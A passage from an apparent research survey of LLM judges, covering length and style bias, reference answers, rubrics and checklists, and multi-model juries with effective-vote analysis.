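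### Overcorrection towards short answers

A warning that does change verdicts can make the judge overcorrect. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) may show this in a comparison of two prompts, which averaged the accuracy of 11 open-weight judges using both answer orders. One was a standard prompt that asked the judge to pick the better answer, and the other also told it to consider factual accuracy and verbosity.

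On adversarial items, where the worse answer has superficial appeal, the second prompt raised accuracy from 61.7% to 67.8%. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, it lowered accuracy from 74.6% to 70.9%. These results are consistent with the judge becoming stricter about extra text, which is often padding in adversarial items but may be detail that people want in MT-Bench answers. A third prompt showed the opposite pattern, with 54.0% on adversarial items and 76.5% on MT-Bench.

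The comparison can't show that the instruction to favor brief responses caused the drop in agreement, because the prompts also differ in other ways. A version that gave the judge both this instruction and a reference answer still scored 76.7% on MT-Bench. Some of the drop may also reflect the human voters' own length bias.

Clearer evidence of overcorrection comes from reward models, which are trained to score answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares correct answers with wordier versions that are also correct. An older reward model favored the wordy versions, while several newer ones penalized them. Trying to remove length bias can even make a model prefer a concise wrong answer to a correct one. A prompted judge could make the same mistake, but the size of the effect doesn't carry over from models trained to score.

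### Why a warning can fail

One possible reason is that the judge doesn't recognize what influenced it. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared answers with labels that gave each one a date or author. On 100 pairs of answers to general questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, but only 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Both models attributed their choices to qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none of their explanations mentioned the labels.

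The judges wrote these explanations after choosing, and nobody asked them about the labels, so they might have detected the influence if prompted. Still, a developer who reads a judge's explanations to check whether a warning worked could easily be misled.

Length is also partly evidence of quality. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges correctly preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. A judge therefore has to assess how much of the extra text is useful instead of just disregarding length, and a warning about length doesn't include a method for doing this.

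The mathematics test has a similar problem. A judge that can't solve the question itself might reasonably trust a worked solution over a bare number, which gives it nothing to check. Reminding the judge that longer isn't always better doesn't help it find the arithmetic mistake in the worked solution.

### Changing the answers instead

A developer can also remove the cue before the judge sees it. If two answers differ only in markdown, stripping it from both makes them identical, so a preference for markdown can't affect the verdict. But this also removes useful formatting, such as a table that makes a comparison readable or indentation in code. The loss may matter little for ordinary prose. In a small check by Soumik, two people preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five LLM judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

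Length is harder to equalize. Cutting the longer answer can remove content, and padding the shorter one adds filler. Having another model rewrite both to the same length can introduce errors, so someone would need to check that the facts are unchanged. Equalizing length also hides a real difference if one system is needlessly wordy and users would mind.

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tested SciStyleExtractor, a method for judging scientific ideas. It balanced ignoring style and recognizing scientific substance better than direct judging did, but the rankings were still somewhat unstable.

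### Asking the judge to reconsider

Yang and colleagues built a separate model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, to review the judge's verdicts. They trained the detector but left the judge unchanged. It works as follows:

1. The judge picks an answer.
2. The detector reads the question, the answers, the verdict and the name of the judge. It writes an analysis and decides whether the verdict is biased.
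3. If it finds no bias, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the judge reads the analysis and decides again.
4. The process repeats until the detector finds no bias or reaches a set limit.

On the length test, the warning raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 56.2% to 57.6%, whereas an 8-billion-parameter detector raised it to 94.0%. The detector also raised GPT-4o's score from 71.6% to 91.2%. It writes about 470 tokens per comparison and takes about 1.5 seconds.

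Much of this gain may come from a second opinion on the mathematics. With the warning prompt, the judge had to answer without explaining, while the detector worked through the problem at length. When GPT-4o was given only the detector's verdict that its choice was biased, its accuracy reached just 76.4%, and the rest of the gain came from reading the detector's analysis.

The analysis can help even when it is wrong. In an example from *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, the question is how many minutes a sleepwalker spent asleep in bed, and the correct answer is 452. The detector calculates 498 and marks both answers wrong. It still flags the judge's choice as biased, and the judge switches to 452. When there are only two answers, telling the judge that its choice was biased also hints that it should pick the other one.

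Gains were smaller on outside benchmarks. On length-related items from LLMBar, the 8-billion-parameter detector raised the average accuracy of eight judges from 68.1% to 69.1%, and a 14-billion-parameter version raised it to 79.2%. Yin and colleagues also tested the smaller detector with three newer judges. It improved accuracy on length for all three, but reduced it on formatting, which wasn't in its training data. It also made all three less consistent when the answers swapped places, even though its training data covered position bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

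Yin and colleagues got more reliable gains by having the judge review its own verdict for a named bias and then decide again. On length, Gemma rose from 76.4% to 91.6% and Claude from 94.0% to 98.6%. On formatting, the three judges gained 0.8 to 4.4 points. Naming the bias mattered for length, since Claude reached only 94.8% when it checked for "any systematic bias".

Self-review worked less well than a warning against invented citations. Of the 106 items with invented citations that Claude initially got wrong, self-review corrected 28 and the warning corrected 62. In one case, Claude recognized during its review that a cited paper was fraudulent, but it decided that it had originally chosen the answer for its relevance and kept the wrong verdict.

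The results for length may also overstate the benefit of self-review. The longer answer is always wrong in this test, and a judge checking itself for a preference for long answers has reason to reconsider only when it picked the longer one. Yang and colleagues' detector still worked on a reversed set where the longer answer was always correct, but a version trained only to label verdicts as biased or unbiased, without writing an analysis, got every item in that set wrong.

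## Do reference answers keep the judge on substance?

Reference answers keep the judge on substance mainly when a question has one right answer, the judge can't work it out itself, and the reference is correct. A reference can also help a judge choose between two open-ended answers, but it makes grading too strict when a good answer can differ from the reference.

### What a reference changes

Without a reference, a judge has to work out the right answer before it can grade other answers. If it can't, it may grade them on how they look, as Llama 3.1 70B may have done in the mathematics test from the previous section. With a reference, the judge only has to compare each answer with the right one.

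Zheng and colleagues noticed in 2023 that judges struggled with mathematics, reasoning and coding questions, and found that showing the judge a model-written answer raised its agreement with people. However, in *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues checked the 40 mathematics and reasoning references in MT-Bench and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference gives 0 and concludes that there is no triangle, but the area is 3, so a judge that trusted the reference would fail every correct answer.

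Krumdick and colleagues corrected these references and added 160 business and finance questions with expert-written answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and analysts marked each answer right or wrong. Five of the models then judged pairs containing one correct and one incorrect answer. The table shows kappa for three of these judges, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

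| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Self-written reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

With a human reference, GPT-4o and Llama judged answers almost as well on questions they had got wrong themselves as on questions they had got right. The analysts had read the same references before labelling, which may have somewhat raised their agreement with the judges.

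A good reference can also make up for a weaker judge. When marking single answers right or wrong, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own. But in pairwise judging, GPT-4o scored higher, at 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o references that people had checked, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a reference that looked right but contained an error. Checking a model's answer is usually less work than writing one.

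### References the judge writes itself

A judge can also answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. This needs no outside help, but a wrong answer can make its judgments worse. In the table, GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.51 to 0.78 on questions it answered correctly and fell from 0.28 to 0.14 on those it got wrong.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested 11 judges that marked single answers as correct or incorrect. On MMLU-Pro, having the judge write its own reference answer worked better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning only for judges that could answer more than half the questions correctly. The researchers expect this threshold to vary between datasets.

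Self-written references also tied each judge's verdicts more closely to its own answers. After controlling for whether the graded answer was correct, the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly rose by about 0.35 on average. Lin and colleagues see this as useful for choosing a judge, since the model that answers best will probably also judge best. But the judge's mistakes also carry over into its verdicts. On the HMMT problem described earlier, a judge whose own reference contained the common mistake would pass every solution with that mistake and fail the correct ones.

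### Telling the judge how to use the reference

Shi and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They had 11 open-weight judges pick the better answer in 1,385 human-labeled pairs from five datasets. With a basic prompt and no reference, the judges agreed with the human labels 72.3% of the time. Agreement rose to 74.0% and 74.8% with two existing prompts that included a reference from GPT-4o but few instructions for using it.

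A prompt with explicit guidance reached 79.1%. It told the judge to check facts against the reference, compare how closely each answer matched it, and discourage content that went beyond it. The same researchers' detailed prompt without a reference scored 73.7%, so the reference and its guidance added 5.4 points, or about 4 going by the results for individual judges. Five of those judges show where the gains came from:

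| Judge | Basic prompt | Detailed prompt, no reference | Detailed prompt with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81.5% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% |

The weakest judges improved most, although more than half of Mistral's improvement came from the better prompt. GPT-4o improved only from 86.9% to 87.6% when judging with references it had written.

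Strong judges may still benefit from better references. An expert edited 23 of GPT-4o's references for adversarial items without seeing the answers to be judged. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the whole adversarial set from 86.8% to 88.4%. But GPT-4o had misjudged all 23 items before the edits, so its score could hardly have fallen. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose similarly, from 86.7% to 88.6%, which is somewhat better evidence because the items weren't chosen because GPT-4.1 had misjudged them.

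Agreement between the 11 judges rose from 76.6% with the detailed reference-free prompt to 81.4% with the reference. Higher agreement doesn't by itself show better judging, because a mistake in a shared reference can lead all the judges to the same wrong verdict.

Several references help, at best, only a little more than one. When judges judged each pair separately with each of several models' references and took a majority vote, accuracy rose by less than a point. Putting three references into one prompt did worse than using a single reference with the best prompt.

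### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge can ignore a reference that conflicts with what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 judges and four sets of factual questions. They replaced each correct reference with a wrong one and wrote two answers, one matching the correct reference and one matching the wrong one. A judge that follows its reference should pass the matching answer and fail the other, even if the reference is wrong.

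One example asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The replacement reference and the answer being judged are both Bing Russell, but the judge reasons that the correct answer should be Shere Khan and marks the answer incorrect.

On science questions, replacing the reference with a random answer of the same type cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. GPT-4o passed only 14% of the answers that matched the false reference. Plausible replacements caused smaller drops, and GPT-4o's accuracy was 77.1% with them.

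The judge's own beliefs seem to cause the drop. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer, the drop almost disappeared. The drop was larger when the replacement was a famous person, and smaller for facts that change quickly, where the judge's beliefs are presumably weaker.

Prompting didn't solve the problem for GPT-4o, the only judge tested this way. With random replacements on the science questions, the gap between true and false references was 48.7 points. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference cut the gap to 34.1 points, giving examples left it almost unchanged at 49.2, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 66.2. With plausible replacements, step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap.

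GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and Qwen 3 30B lost much less in its reasoning version than in its standard one. Current reasoning models are therefore probably less prone to disregarding references. But if newer judges follow references more faithfully, they will also overrule fewer mistaken ones, so errors in the references will do more damage.

### Incomplete references make grading too strict

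Without a reference answer, judges tend to be too generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) attributes this to most answers seeming strong in isolation, so ratings bunch near the top of the scale. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala report the same tendency in experiments covering three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (2026).

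A reference can also make the judge too strict. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) checked a reference-based judge's verdicts on 624 answers to factual questions. The judge passed 5 incorrect answers and failed 66 correct ones, mostly because the list of accepted answers was incomplete. Some references were also out of date.

So a match with the reference is good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. In a later sample, the researchers estimated that a dataset's reference-based labels were wrong for about 30% of the answers they marked incorrect, but for only about 4% of those they marked correct.

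Their grader, FactForm, treats the two cases differently:

1. Search Wikipedia using only the question, and turn the results into a short factual note. The answer plays no part in the search, so it can't influence which evidence the judge sees.
2. If the answer matches a reference, accept it without consulting the note.
3. If it doesn't match, follow the note.
4. If the note doesn't settle the question, give a score based on how close the answer is to the reference or, if it is simply different, on what the judge knows.

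A false statement about the thing asked lowers the score even when the answer matches a reference.

Feng and colleagues compared FactForm on new answers with a judge that saw only the references and gave a yes-or-no verdict. On correct answers, FactForm's average error was 0.082, compared with 0.198 for the yes-or-no judge, where 1 would mean failing all of them. On incorrect answers, FactForm's error was higher, at 0.073 compared with 0.027. FactForm was better overall, but a developer who mainly wants to avoid passing wrong answers might prefer the yes-or-no judge.

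### Which biases a reference reduces or adds

References seem to make judges less dependent on superficial appeal. On the adversarial items, references raised the average accuracy of Shi and colleagues' judges from 67.8% to 74.9%. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) gave a fast judge references from GPT-5.6. The judge's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 88.0% on JudgeBench, and from 68.4% to 83.0% on RM-Bench, whose answers vary in length and formatting. Much of this improvement probably comes from GPT-5.6 solving the problems, since each judgment required a new reference. So the gains are only indirect evidence that references reduce length or style bias.

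A reference answer's effect on self-preference depends on who wrote it. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers, whatever the reference. Human references narrowed this gap, while self-written ones made it wider than it was with no reference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference when judges had reference answers.

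A reference can also make a judge prefer answers that resemble it. Shi and colleagues tried a prompt that told judges to pick the answer closer to the reference in meaning and style. With this prompt, the 11 open-weight judges averaged 77.7% accuracy, but GPT-4o scored 84.6%, down from 86.9% with the basic prompt and no reference. Their best prompt carries a milder version of this risk because it tells the judge to discourage anything beyond the reference, which could penalize useful detail when the reference is brief.

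If one of the models being compared wrote the reference, that model's answers will probably resemble the reference more than the other answers do. It is safer to take the reference from another source and tell the judge to use it for facts, not wording. References don't replace order swapping, and Krumdick et al. and Shi et al. both still judged every pair in both orders.

### When there are many good answers

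A reference is least reliable for finding errors in a text that could have been written in many ways. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had judges look for errors in news summaries. They scored the judges on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. Judges scored 0.552 with a correct reference summary and 0.565 with neither the reference nor the article. When judges had the article, adding the reference removed 82% of the precision that the article had provided.

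An accurate summary can mention facts that the reference leaves out. Suppose an article gives four reasons for a factory's closure and the reference summary mentions two. A judge that treats the reference as complete may flag a summary that mentions the other two, even though the article supports them. To check a summary's accuracy, the judge needs the article itself. Kumar and colleagues found that judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors they found with the full source.

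Yet references helped Shi and colleagues' judges choose between two summaries, raising accuracy from 71.0% to 74.5%. The reference serves a different purpose in each task. One good summary can show the judge what to look for when comparing two others, though it can't list every true statement.

*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, instructs the judge to compare each essay with a reference solution but to give credit for legally sound departures from it. To check the judge, the researchers also submit the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that merely repeats the facts. A judge that uses the reference properly should score the first well above the other two. These controls wouldn't show whether the judge recognizes a sound alternative, so a developer would also need good answers that depart from the reference. Another option is to turn the reference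 into a rubric that lists what any good answer must contain.

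## Do rubrics and checklists make judging less biased?

Rubrics and checklists usually make judges agree more with one another, and often slightly more with people, but little direct evidence shows that they reduce length or style bias. A rubric that mostly lists things to include can favor long answers even when the judge applies it perfectly.

### General and specific rubrics

A general rubric applies the same criteria, such as accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and safety, to every prompt. An instance-specific rubric has criteria written for one prompt. If a user asks how high Mount Everest is, a judge using a general rubric checks whether the answer is accurate, while a judge using a specific one checks whether it gives 8,849 meters. A checklist is a rubric made of yes-or-no questions, usually with equal weights.

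Specific criteria help most when the judge doesn't know the subject well. In *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored 490 pairs of medical answers, each with one correct answer and one containing a plausible falsehood. With a general rubric, the results depended heavily on which model was judging, but less so as the criteria became more specific. On the hardest pairs, removing the criteria that checked particular facts raised the share of tied scores from 3.6% to 39%.

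### Turning verdicts into a score

Criteria can carry positive points for things an answer should do and negative points for things it shouldn't. A simple formula is

score = (points earned − penalties) / total positive points

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a fever in a two-month-old baby, and the rubric is:

- +10: says that a doctor should see the baby urgently
- +4: explains how to take the baby's temperature
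- +2: says to keep feeding the baby
- −8: recommends aspirin

An answer scores 12/16 = 0.75 if it advises taking the baby to a doctor and mentions feeding. If it also recommends aspirin, it scores (12 − 8)/16 = 0.25.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula, which gives credit for avoiding each undesirable thing and divides by the total of the points, ignoring their signs. The two answers then score 20/24 = 0.83 and 12/24 = 0.50, so recommending aspirin lowers the score by a third of the maximum instead of half. A blank answer scores 8/24 = 0.33 because it doesn't recommend aspirin.

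*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. Any safety-critical error reduces the score for the whole item to zero.

### Separate verdicts or one overall score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. It sends each criterion to the judge, GPT-4.1, in a separate request. Farrow and colleagues counted an average of 11.45 criteria per question in their sample, so grading one answer takes about 11 calls.

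A judge can also return all its verdicts in one call, or read the rubric and give a single overall score. A prompt in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) asks the judge to do both, first answering each checklist question and then rating the response from 1 to 5. An overall score lets the judge consider something the rubric left out. But it also lets the judge decide how much each criterion counts, so a preference for length or polish can affect the score without changing any individual verdict.

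Judging each rubric criterion in a separate call costs less than the number of calls suggests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared this approach with judging the whole rubric at once, using nine datasets with nearly five criteria per item on average. Separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 1.2 times as much with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With either approach, these judges compared about the same with two cheaper classifier models, which suggests that the choice didn't change their accuracy much.

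The main argument for scoring each criterion in a separate call is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in 12 judges grading essays. On one set of essays, the median judge had a halo score of 0.19, while two human graders had 0.36 and 0.47. The study treats the comparison with people as unresolved, and it doesn't test whether separate calls would lower the judges' halo scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that putting several criteria in one prompt also makes their order matter.

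### Do rubrics improve agreement?

HealthBench includes physicians' verdicts on 34 consensus criteria, each of which applies to many conversations. It compares these with the judge's verdicts using macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". Each F1 score combines how often the judge gives that verdict when physicians do with how often physicians agree when the judge gives it. Because the two scores count equally, a judge can't do well by always giving the more common verdict.

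GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on this measure, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the test on 3,000 of the responses. Physicians also disagree with one another, as three comparisons show:

| Test | Judge and physicians | Physicians and other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, 52 English conversations | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| JHealthBench-L, in Japanese | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, in Chinese | 0.93 | 0.90 |

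The first two rows come from *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. Its judge matched the final labels, which settled the physicians' disagreements, about as well as the less accurate of two physicians did. The judge scored 0.85, and the physicians scored 0.86 and 0.90. The 0.76 measures how well those two physicians agreed with each other, so it isn't directly comparable to the judge's 0.85.

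Agreement is lower on some specialist tasks. In *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on a cancer of the nose and throat, four judges agreed with physicians on 70.5% to 77.8% of criteria, with kappas of 0.39 to 0.55.

These tests measure how well judges apply a rubric, but not whether they would do worse without one. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison. It breaks a quality such as fluency into yes-or-no questions, about 25 per quality for news summaries, and scores the text by the share of "yes" answers. One chatbot reply got a "yes" on seven of eight questions about naturalness, so it scored 0.88. People gave it full marks, while the rating method G-Eval gave it 2 out of 5.

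A checklist can make judges much more consistent with one another without bringing them much closer to human ratings. Across 12 judges grading news summaries, the checklist raised agreement between judges from 0.09 to 0.48, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Every judge's rank correlation with human ratings also rose, but only by 0.01 to 0.27, or about 0.08 on average. On chatbot replies, that correlation rose for 10 of the 12 judges.

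TICK (2024) and RocketEval (2025) are also checklist methods. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues tested six ways of having GPT-4o write a checklist for each task, one of which used an adapted version of TICK's prompt. They used eight judges and collected ten verdicts per item. In pairwise judging, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist, but in pointwise scoring the benefits were inconsistent.

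They also tried using a checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed. In pairwise judging, this made a statistically significant difference for 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method, but in pointwise scoring it made no significant difference for any of them. No method was best for every judge, though TICK's prompt was best for three judges in pairwise judging.

Criteria may add little when the judge already has the correct answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six judges graded answers to Taiwanese exam questions. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer left agreement between judges almost unchanged, at 0.888 compared with 0.880. Removing the official answer as well cut agreement to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. No human examiners graded these answers, so the figures don't show whether the judges' grades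 were accurate.

### Who writes the criteria, and what goes wrong

Experts know which mistakes matter, but their time is expensive. Zhao and colleagues relied on 14 clinicians, who followed rules to avoid common problems: each criterion covers one behavior, no medical claim counts twice, and the weights reflect clinical importance and potential harm. Counting a claim twice would give it too much weight. For example, if a rubric gives 5 points for recommending rest and another 5 for advising against exercise, a response earns 10 points for one piece of advice.

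Models write criteria faster but make more of these mistakes. When Lee and colleagues relied on a model alone, it often confused related qualities, such as coherence and fluency. So they had people write the first questions, then used GPT-4o to add more and filter out poor ones. Human checkers still found duplicates, but removing them barely changed the correlation with human ratings.

A model can also write a criterion that is wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested 11 models on tasks where the evidence can't support the conclusion the user asks for. One task was to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, using documents that contain no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, which treats missing evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out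 of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

Across 150 such tasks, an unsupported answer scored at least as high as an honest one on 8% to 26% of each model's rubrics. These rates depend heavily on the model that labels answers as unsupported. On a harder set, changing only that model's configuration raised the rate for the same answers from 33% to 76%.

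Rubrics with vague criteria or missing penalties let errors through. Farrow and colleagues inserted one clinical error into otherwise unchanged answers and scored both versions with HealthBench's rubrics. The most common result was a tie. With ties counted as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the time, where 50% is chance. The figure was 61% for criteria specific to the question and 54% for general ones. Clinicians reviewed a sample and concluded in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

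Rubric writers can't list every possible wrong dose in advance. With a criterion added for each known type of error, the judge caught 91% of the fabricated evidence but also often flagged real studies as fabricated. Checking claims against search results caught about 78% of the errors in a sample where the rubric had produced a tie. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, though some of those answers may have contained real errors.

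Even a well-written criterion doesn't work if the judge gives credit for merely mentioning the topic. If the criterion is "explains that aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in children", a lenient judge might pass an answer that only says to be careful with aspirin. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models on medical answers. GPT-5 wrongly passed 4.4% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini 10.3% and Qwen3-30B-A3B 37.1%. In a larger collection of wrongly passed criteria, the answer met only one part of a two-part criterion in 33% of cases, and was merely on the right topic in 21%. Splitting compound criteria should help with the first problem, but the second requires a stricter judge or more precise wording.

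### Why a list of things to include can favor long answers

Suppose a user asks how to treat a mild ankle sprain. The rubric gives one point each for mentioning rest, ice, compression, elevation, pain relief, exercises, recovery time and when to see a doctor. A short answer covers the four most useful points correctly and scores 4/8 = 0.5. A much longer answer mentions all eight and scores 8/8 = 1, even though it says to hold ice directly against the skin for an hour, which can damage the skin.

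Every verdict from the judge is correct, so the bias comes from the rubric. A 4-point penalty for the dangerous advice would lower the long answer's score to 0.5. HealthBench includes penalties like this. *Does the Citation Matter?* used 41,180 HealthBench criteria, and about 30% of them describe content to avoid.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length by asking two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. Scores rose by an average of 0.058, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every extra 1,000 characters. The detailed answers probably contained more useful information, so length bias doesn't explain the whole increase. Correcting for length left the ranking of ten models unchanged on one set of cases, but moved a different model into second place on another. HealthBench Professional, a later version for clinicians' questions, also adjusts its scores for length,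 according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

Other studies found a weaker link between length and score. In Lin's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's but scored about the same, 0.875 compared with 0.868. The judges could still have favored length if the shorter answers were better. Judges from each model family scored the two families' answers within about 0.01 of each other, so there was no clear self-preference. In *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), which grades image descriptions, the correlation between length and score was −0.08 for one model and 0.17 for another. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that length had a correlation of 0.39 with a model's essay scores and 0.71 with human scores.

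*RubricRobustness* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of padding. According to Farrow and colleagues, adding irrelevant text changed HealthBench scores much less than negating sentences did. That suggests some resistance to filler, but it doesn't show that the rubric is responsible. A direct test would have the same judge score Soumik's expanded and shortened answers with and without a specific rubric.

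There is even less evidence on style. In Feuer and colleagues' study, the judge that heavily marked down sarcastic answers already had a list of general criteria. Rubrics don't prevent excessive strictness either. Rao and Callison-Burch found that people gave essays by English learners one of the top two marks in 36.3% of cases, while each of the three main LLM judges did so in at most 4.2%.

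## Is a jury of different models better than one judge?

A jury of different models is usually better than its average member, but often no better than its best one. Its members make many of the same mistakes, and voting does not remove a bias they all share.

A jury of different models can outvote an error that only some of its members make, whereas repeated votes by one model keep all of that model's biases. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known case for juries. Its jury had three small models from different companies, each judging alone: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On factual questions, the judges saw a reference answer and decided by majority vote whether the answer being evaluated was correct. On hard questions from Chatbot Arena, the jury averaged its members' scores.

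The table compares the jury with its members and with GPT-4, the usual judge at the time. The first three columns show agreement (kappa) with human graders on three sets of factual questions. The last column shows rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's user ranking.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Arena ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
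| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Jury of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The jury beat GPT-4 in every column and cost seven to eight times less. Its lead over its best member was much smaller, and on HotpotQA Haiku alone did slightly better than the jury. GPT-4's prompt explains part of its poor result. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was relying on its own knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

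The jury also reduced self-preference. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second on the Arena questions, although users had ranked it fourth. On one set of harder factual questions, each model overestimated its own accuracy by more than any other judge did. In a majority vote, one judge's favoritism changes the result only when the other two disagree.

### The Condorcet argument

The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematical case for juries in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters join. If independent judges are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of nine is right 90%.

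Independence here means that, for a given item, knowing that one judge is wrong doesn't make it more likely that another is. If the nine judges always made the same mistakes, their majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as each judge alone. Language models learn from similar data in similar ways, so we have good reason to expect them to share some mistakes.

### Nine judges, about two effective votes

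Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many mistakes judges share. The jury had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

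The effective number of votes translates the shared mistakes into an equivalent number of independent judges. Score each judge 1 when it is wrong on an item and 0 when it is right. Suppose these errors all have variance v, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is φ. The average error of k judges then has variance

[k × v + k(k − 1) × φv] / k² = (v/k) × [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The average of n independent judges would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

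n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

On MNLI, Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391. Nine judges are therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, and three are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391) = 1.68. Adding more judges can't raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, unless they lower the average correlation.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the jury would be if its members voted independently. The simulation used each judge's error rates on easy, medium and hard items separately, so that judges wouldn't appear to share mistakes just because some items were hard for all of them. The last row of the table shows the same test on RewardBench.

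| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single judge | Jury | Simulated independent jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On the three datasets with 100 human labels, the jury fell 8 to 22 points short of independent voting. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people disagreed most about the items that all nine judges got wrong. But even on MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes.

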